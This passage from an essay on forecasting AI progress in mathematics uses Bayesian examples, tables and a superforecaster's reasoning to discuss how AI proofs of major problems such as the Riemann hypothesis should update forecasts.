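A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a problem is difficult. In July, after Claude had tried over 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis without proving it, Jarred Sumner urged it to take a leap of faith. Claude answered, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder," according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that such a system could prove the hypothesis, and that a capable system would succeed in one attempt out of five. The failure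 should have lowered her estimate only from 10% to about 8%.

### Hard for people and hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. One reason this happens in mathematics is that a problem can stay open because few people have worked on it, whereas a company can run thousands of AI agents on it. Litt says that some problems are stated in terms that perhaps ten people understand. His example of a hard problem that mainly needs attention is whether M23, a group of 10,200,960 symmetries, can arise from the solutions of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients. He was sure that it would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its yearly mathematics budget on it.

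Epoch AI's collection of open problems allows a rough test of whether human grades predict which problems AI can solve. If they did, the share solved should fall as the grade rises. By autumn 2026, AI had solved 27% of the problems graded "moderately interesting", 11% and 17% of those in the next two grades, and 33% of the "breakthroughs". The test is weak because the grades measure importance rather than difficulty, and because the top grade contains only three problems. Still, the results would have surprised anyone who expected AI to solve the lower-graded problems first.

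This explains the direction of the recent errors better than the first explanation does. People noticed the famous problems that machines solved early, and most of those had looked hopeless by human standards. But it doesn't explain why forecasters also underestimated scores on school competition problems, which people had never considered out of reach.

### "It needs a new idea"

Mathematicians often explain why a problem will stay open by saying that it needs a new idea. Litt presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would involve objects and theories that didn't yet exist. This explanation combines two forecasts, though it sounds like a description of the problem. One is that no combination of known ideas will be enough, and the other is that nobody will find the new idea soon.

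A forecaster should give each its own probability. Say she is 80% sure that a problem needs a new idea. If it does, she gives a machine a 5% chance of solving it this year, and if it doesn't, 30%. Her forecast is then

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 10%

More than half of that 10% comes from the chance that she is wrong and no new idea is needed. Someone certain that a new idea is needed would say 5%.

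Jonathan Keating never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved, but he told Hindustan Times that the proof used many familiar ideas. If the full Riemann proof turns out to contain a new idea, the first forecast was right and the second was wrong. Litt sees no sharp boundary between new and known techniques, since a new technique is arguably a hundred known things put together in some way.

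### Knowing the problems and knowing the machines

Mathematicians know why a problem has resisted solution and AI researchers know how fast the methods are improving, but few people know both. Williamson admits that only two years ago, he and many other mathematicians predicted that language models wouldn't give useful answers to their questions. In early May 2026, he was still preparing slides to persuade colleagues that the models could sometimes help with research. Several have since told him that AI companies will soon abandon mathematics for something else, which he calls "wishful thinking".

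In 1958, Simon and Newell had the opposite weakness. They understood their program but not how much harder it would be to prove an important new theorem. The 2022 tournament also fits this pattern. AI experts did better than superforecasters on benchmarks, where the outcome depends mostly on the machines. Three years later, though, the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the Millennium problems.

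Knowing both mathematics and AI isn't enough, however. Litt is a number theorist who follows AI closely, but he based his forecast mainly on his knowledge of mathematics. He said in the same interview that progress in AI had hardly changed his estimate for the Riemann hypothesis. He hadn't seen AI do the things he thought high-quality research required.

### One cause behind many problems

Forecasts can be good when the method stays the same. Number theorists ask, for example, whether a given whole number is the sum of three cubes. They know roughly how much computing each case needs, so they can use the growth of computing power to predict when somebody will settle it. Litt says these predictions are reasonably accurate. The 2021 extrapolation for the MATH benchmark failed because it assumed that only the size of the models would change, but Google also changed the training.

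A historical rate of solution has the same weakness, since it describes problems that people solved without AI. If machines become able to solve famous problems, the rate will rise for all of them at once. The following example shows how much this matters. I invented every input except the historical rate of 0.6% a year.

Six famous problems are open. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that machines can now solve such problems, each with a probability of 50% a year. Otherwise, each has the old 0.6%. Within a year a machine solves one particular problem, which she had named in advance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that machines have the ability is now

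(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.006) = 0.05 / 0.0554 ≈ 90%

If they have it, the chance that at least one of the other five falls in the next year is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If they don't, it is 1 − 0.994⁵, or about 3%. Together this gives

0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.03 ≈ 88%

Before the solution, she would have said 12%. A forecaster who treats the problems as independent and uses the old rate would say 3% both before and after the solution.

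The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Initial chance that machines have the ability | Yearly chance per problem if they do | Chance of the ability after one success | At least one of five others in a year: before | The same: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% | 46% | 4% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 8% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| 10% | 2% | 27% | 4% | 5% |

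A sceptic who started with a 1% probability that machines have the ability should still end up near 50%, because the success is 83 times as likely if they have it as if they don't (0.5/0.006). Only someone who was almost certain that machines lacked the ability, or who thought it would be slight, can leave the other forecasts roughly unchanged.

The problems that stay open are also evidence. If only one of the six is solved by the end of the year, the 10% rises only to about 23%, because at 50% each we would expect about three solutions. With two solved, as in 2026 if both of the autumn's proofs count, the 10% rises to 98%.

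OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, and the Riemann proof followed 73 days later. Five problems over 73 days make one problem-year, so a forecaster who was at 90% after Navier–Stokes would have given about a 45% chance that another would be solved in that time, compared with 0.6% at the old rate. It was a mistake to treat the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence about fluids alone, though this result doesn't confirm the invented inputs.

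Some people did reason this way. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner, the evening before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line.

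The weak point of the calculation is the word "such", which assumes that the same ability works on all the problems. After two solutions, the calculation gives any remaining problem about a 52% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, close to the price that traders reached for P versus NP. But machines may be able to finish only what people have nearly finished already, and the best-known programme of attack on P versus NP, geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni started around 2001, is very long-term. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that the ability that solved the other two also works on P versus NP should therefore give it about a 16% chance of being solved by the same date. That is still about three times the old price of 5%, and it is consistent with Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the old price was too low and the jump an overreaction.

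Successes with a common cause should also arrive in clusters. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists AI-assisted claims from ten days in November, including near-simultaneous proofs that separate major algebraic complexity classes. Not all of these claims have been checked, and a journalist who collects such claims will find clusters in any busy month.

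By the same calculation, the forecaster's 10% should drop to about 5% if the named problem stays open for a year. In December 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky told people to imagine that an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to react immediately instead of waiting for the news. Mowshowitz recalls adding that they should slowly take back some of that reaction whenever the expected date moved further away. Someone who did both would have needed to update only slightly on 20 November.

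### How one superforecaster reasoned

Dan Mayland's interview with the Forecasting Research Institute is unusual because he explains each step of his forecasts for the LEAP panel's question about AI and the Millennium problems.

1. He examined the wording. "Substantially assist" seemed subjective to him, so he allowed for judges who might read it generously.
2. He looked up the Clay Institute's rules, including the two-year wait, and noticed that the institute had taken seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.
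3. He considered the base rate. He rejected "one in 25 years" because the problems had been around for about 100 years on average and people had solved only one.
4. He asked whether progress on mathematical benchmarks was relevant, and said he didn't know.
5. He reminded himself of Moravec's paradox, so that his own sense of difficulty wouldn't influence the forecast too much.
6. He weighed Demis Hassabis's claim to be close to a solution. This had the largest influence on his forecast, and he described the task as deciding whether Hassabis was a serious person.
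7. He thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040, which might make the problems solvable.
8. He imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why, a technique called a pre-mortem. He concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

The shared cause first appears at step 7, where one development makes all the problems easier. It is missing from step 3 because a historical rate cannot include it. It could have been included at step 4, because benchmark scores are evidence about an ability that would help with every problem. At step 6, Mayland used Hassabis's remark mainly as evidence about one company's progress, although a machine that could solve Navier–Stokes might well solve other problems too.

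Step 3 also mistakenly counts the years before 2000. The Clay Institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so nobody could have solved one before then. Including those years gives one solution in about 700 problem-years, or 0.14% a year, while the rate since 2000 is about 0.6%.

His forecast of 40% for 2030 was bolder than it looks. On his reading of the rules, the waiting period meant that somebody would have to publish the solution by the end of 2028, little more than three years after the survey. At the old rate, the chance of that was about 11%. To reach 40%, he must have given machines roughly a one-in-three chance of acquiring the ability in time. On the same reading, the panel's median forecast of about 20% implies that its members gave machines a 10% chance, or about 4% if they ignored the waiting period.

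For this question, a shared cause lowers the probability. In the invented example, each of the six problems has a 5.5% chance of being solved in the first year. If they were independent, the chance of at least one solution would be 29%, but with the shared cause it is 13%, because the solutions tend to come together. The chance of two or more rises from 4% to 9%. Mayland therefore didn't need to account for this effect to answer well. He would have needed it to estimate how likely a second solution would be within a year of the first, which nobody asked him to do.

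### What the argument from tacit priors is worth

The argument that machines lack an experienced mathematician's judgement describes a real obstacle, which probably contributed to the poor self-checking in First Proof's June round. But the argument includes no estimate of when machines might overcome that obstacle. Someone could have made the same argument in 2022 or in October 2026, and it would have supported the same low forecast both times.

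It is more useful for comparing levels than for predicting dates. A forecaster who accepts it should think machines are less likely to develop new theories than to solve famous open problems, and less likely to succeed in fields with a dozen papers than in crowded ones. To predict a date, she has to connect it to something measurable that should change before machines succeed.

One candidate is learning from repeated attempts. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it. The first results suggested that they struggle to improve this way. If judgement comes from one's own failures, AI systems should start to do well on tests like this before they do research alone.

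This sign would have failed as an early warning for famous open problems, because the Riemann proof came four months after those results. The systems may have improved in between, Alpöge may have supplied the judgement, or the proof may not have needed this kind of learning. The sign may work better for new theories, for which Litt has suggested other signs. He would be impressed if AI produced an interesting new definition, a newly conjectured phenomenon, a new theory or a new technique, and around the start of 2026 he had seen none of these from AI. These are the right things to watch, but somebody would have to define them more precisely before anyone could score a forecast.

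### From mathematics to questions nobody can check

If one ability helps with many mathematical problems, it might also help with law, strategy or history, where no program can check the answer. People drew opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof about whether it would.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks it shows that machines now have more intelligence than nearly every major field requires. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he says that other fields still need specialised knowledge and context, but that the models aren't held back by a lack of raw intelligence. He sells AI, which gives him an incentive to think so. Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that the methods will work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

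In October, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't revealed its procedure or its failure rate. He thought the results might be a step towards general intelligence or merely a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. After the Riemann proof, he added in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it.

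Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran an experiment that bears on the question directly. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same learning procedure. Some copies got mathematics problems and a program that compared their final answers with the right ones. Others got open-ended conversation and a reward model, which is a program trained on human preferences that scores a whole response. The percentages below include three of their trained versions:

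| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none of this training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice on checked mathematics greatly improved both programming and conversation, as Wang could point out, but the gain in conversation was about half of what direct training achieved. Another model, trained with checked answers on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3. The three trained versions in the table have almost the same mathematics score but very different conversation scores, so the mathematics score alone would have been a poor guide to conversation.

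The experiment used a model that is tiny compared with those that prove famous theorems. Another language model judged the conversations, and the responses it preferred weren't necessarily well reasoned.

Among the largest models, those that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others, but not always. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on a general index of capability, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores two points lower than Astra on the general index but three points higher on software engineering. Ranking the two models by their mathematics scores would put them in the wrong order for software engineering, even though computers can check much of the work in both fields.

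Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a different counterexample. He asked why there are still no fully self-driving cars when a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Readers replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry passengers. Driving is also a poor test of how well AI reasons when answers can't be checked, because a crash is easy to detect. His example does fit the February *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI capabilities are "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level questions but struggled to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

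A more serious problem is that in some fields an early check can reward the wrong answer. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* discusses how long astronomers needed to find the shape of the solar system. Copernicus was right that the planets go round the sun, but he wrongly gave them circular orbits, and a better theory with an error like this can at first make worse predictions than the one it replaces. A system trained to predict the positions of planets might have learned to reject his theory. The "candidate framework for quantizing gravity" on VentureBeat's list may face the same problem, since Lean could check its mathematics but not whether it describes nature.

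The Riemann proof is weak evidence about reasoning of this kind, because a narrow skill could also have produced it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that current methods produce good judgement in general, and otherwise expects them to be good only at checkable work. If she thinks the proof had a 60% chance of appearing in the first case and a 40% chance in the second, she should raise her 20% to 27%. She should raise her forecasts much more for programming and other work that a computer can check, because current methods would be good at it in either case.

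### Writing a better forecast

A forecast should first specify the level of ability it is about. "AI will be superhuman at mathematics by 2030" could refer to any of the five levels, and a sensible person might give a 95% chance to AI answering research questions it is given and 15% to it developing a new theory that specialists adopt. Tsimerman and Klainerman would probably agree on the first number, which would narrow down what they disagree about.

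A question about whether AI will solve a problem should also specify who has to accept the solution, how much a person may help, and whether the deadline applies to the proof or to its recognition. Mayland warns that if a question is badly defined, a hundred people may forecast a hundred different questions. It helps to ask a strict version and a loose one. The strict version might require a machine to work from the official statement alone, while the loose one might let a mathematician choose the approach. A checked Lean proof could be enough for both.

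A precisely worded question can still measure the wrong thing. Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu has good terms, including a limit of about $100,000 per paper, but Litt now considers it a very poor proxy for whether machines are better than people at research.

Mathematicians and AI researchers should each forecast the part they know about. AI researchers could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a system will do alone what Alpöge and Claude did together. Number theorists could estimate the chance that such a system would prove the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the prize problems, within a year. If those estimates were 50% and 30%, and the chance of a proof without such a system were 2%, the combined forecast would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16, or 16%. Keeping the estimates separate would make it easier to see whose was wrong if the forecast failed.

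Finally, a forecaster should write down in advance what would change her forecast, and by how much. Say she gives a 30% chance that a third Millennium problem will be solved by the end of 2027. She might plan to raise that to 60% if AI solves another of the "breakthrough" problems in Epoch AI's collection by July, and lower it to 15% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent only if she thinks AI has a one-in-three chance of solving another by July, since ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 15% = 30%. If she thinks the chance is 50%, her forecast today should be 37.5%.
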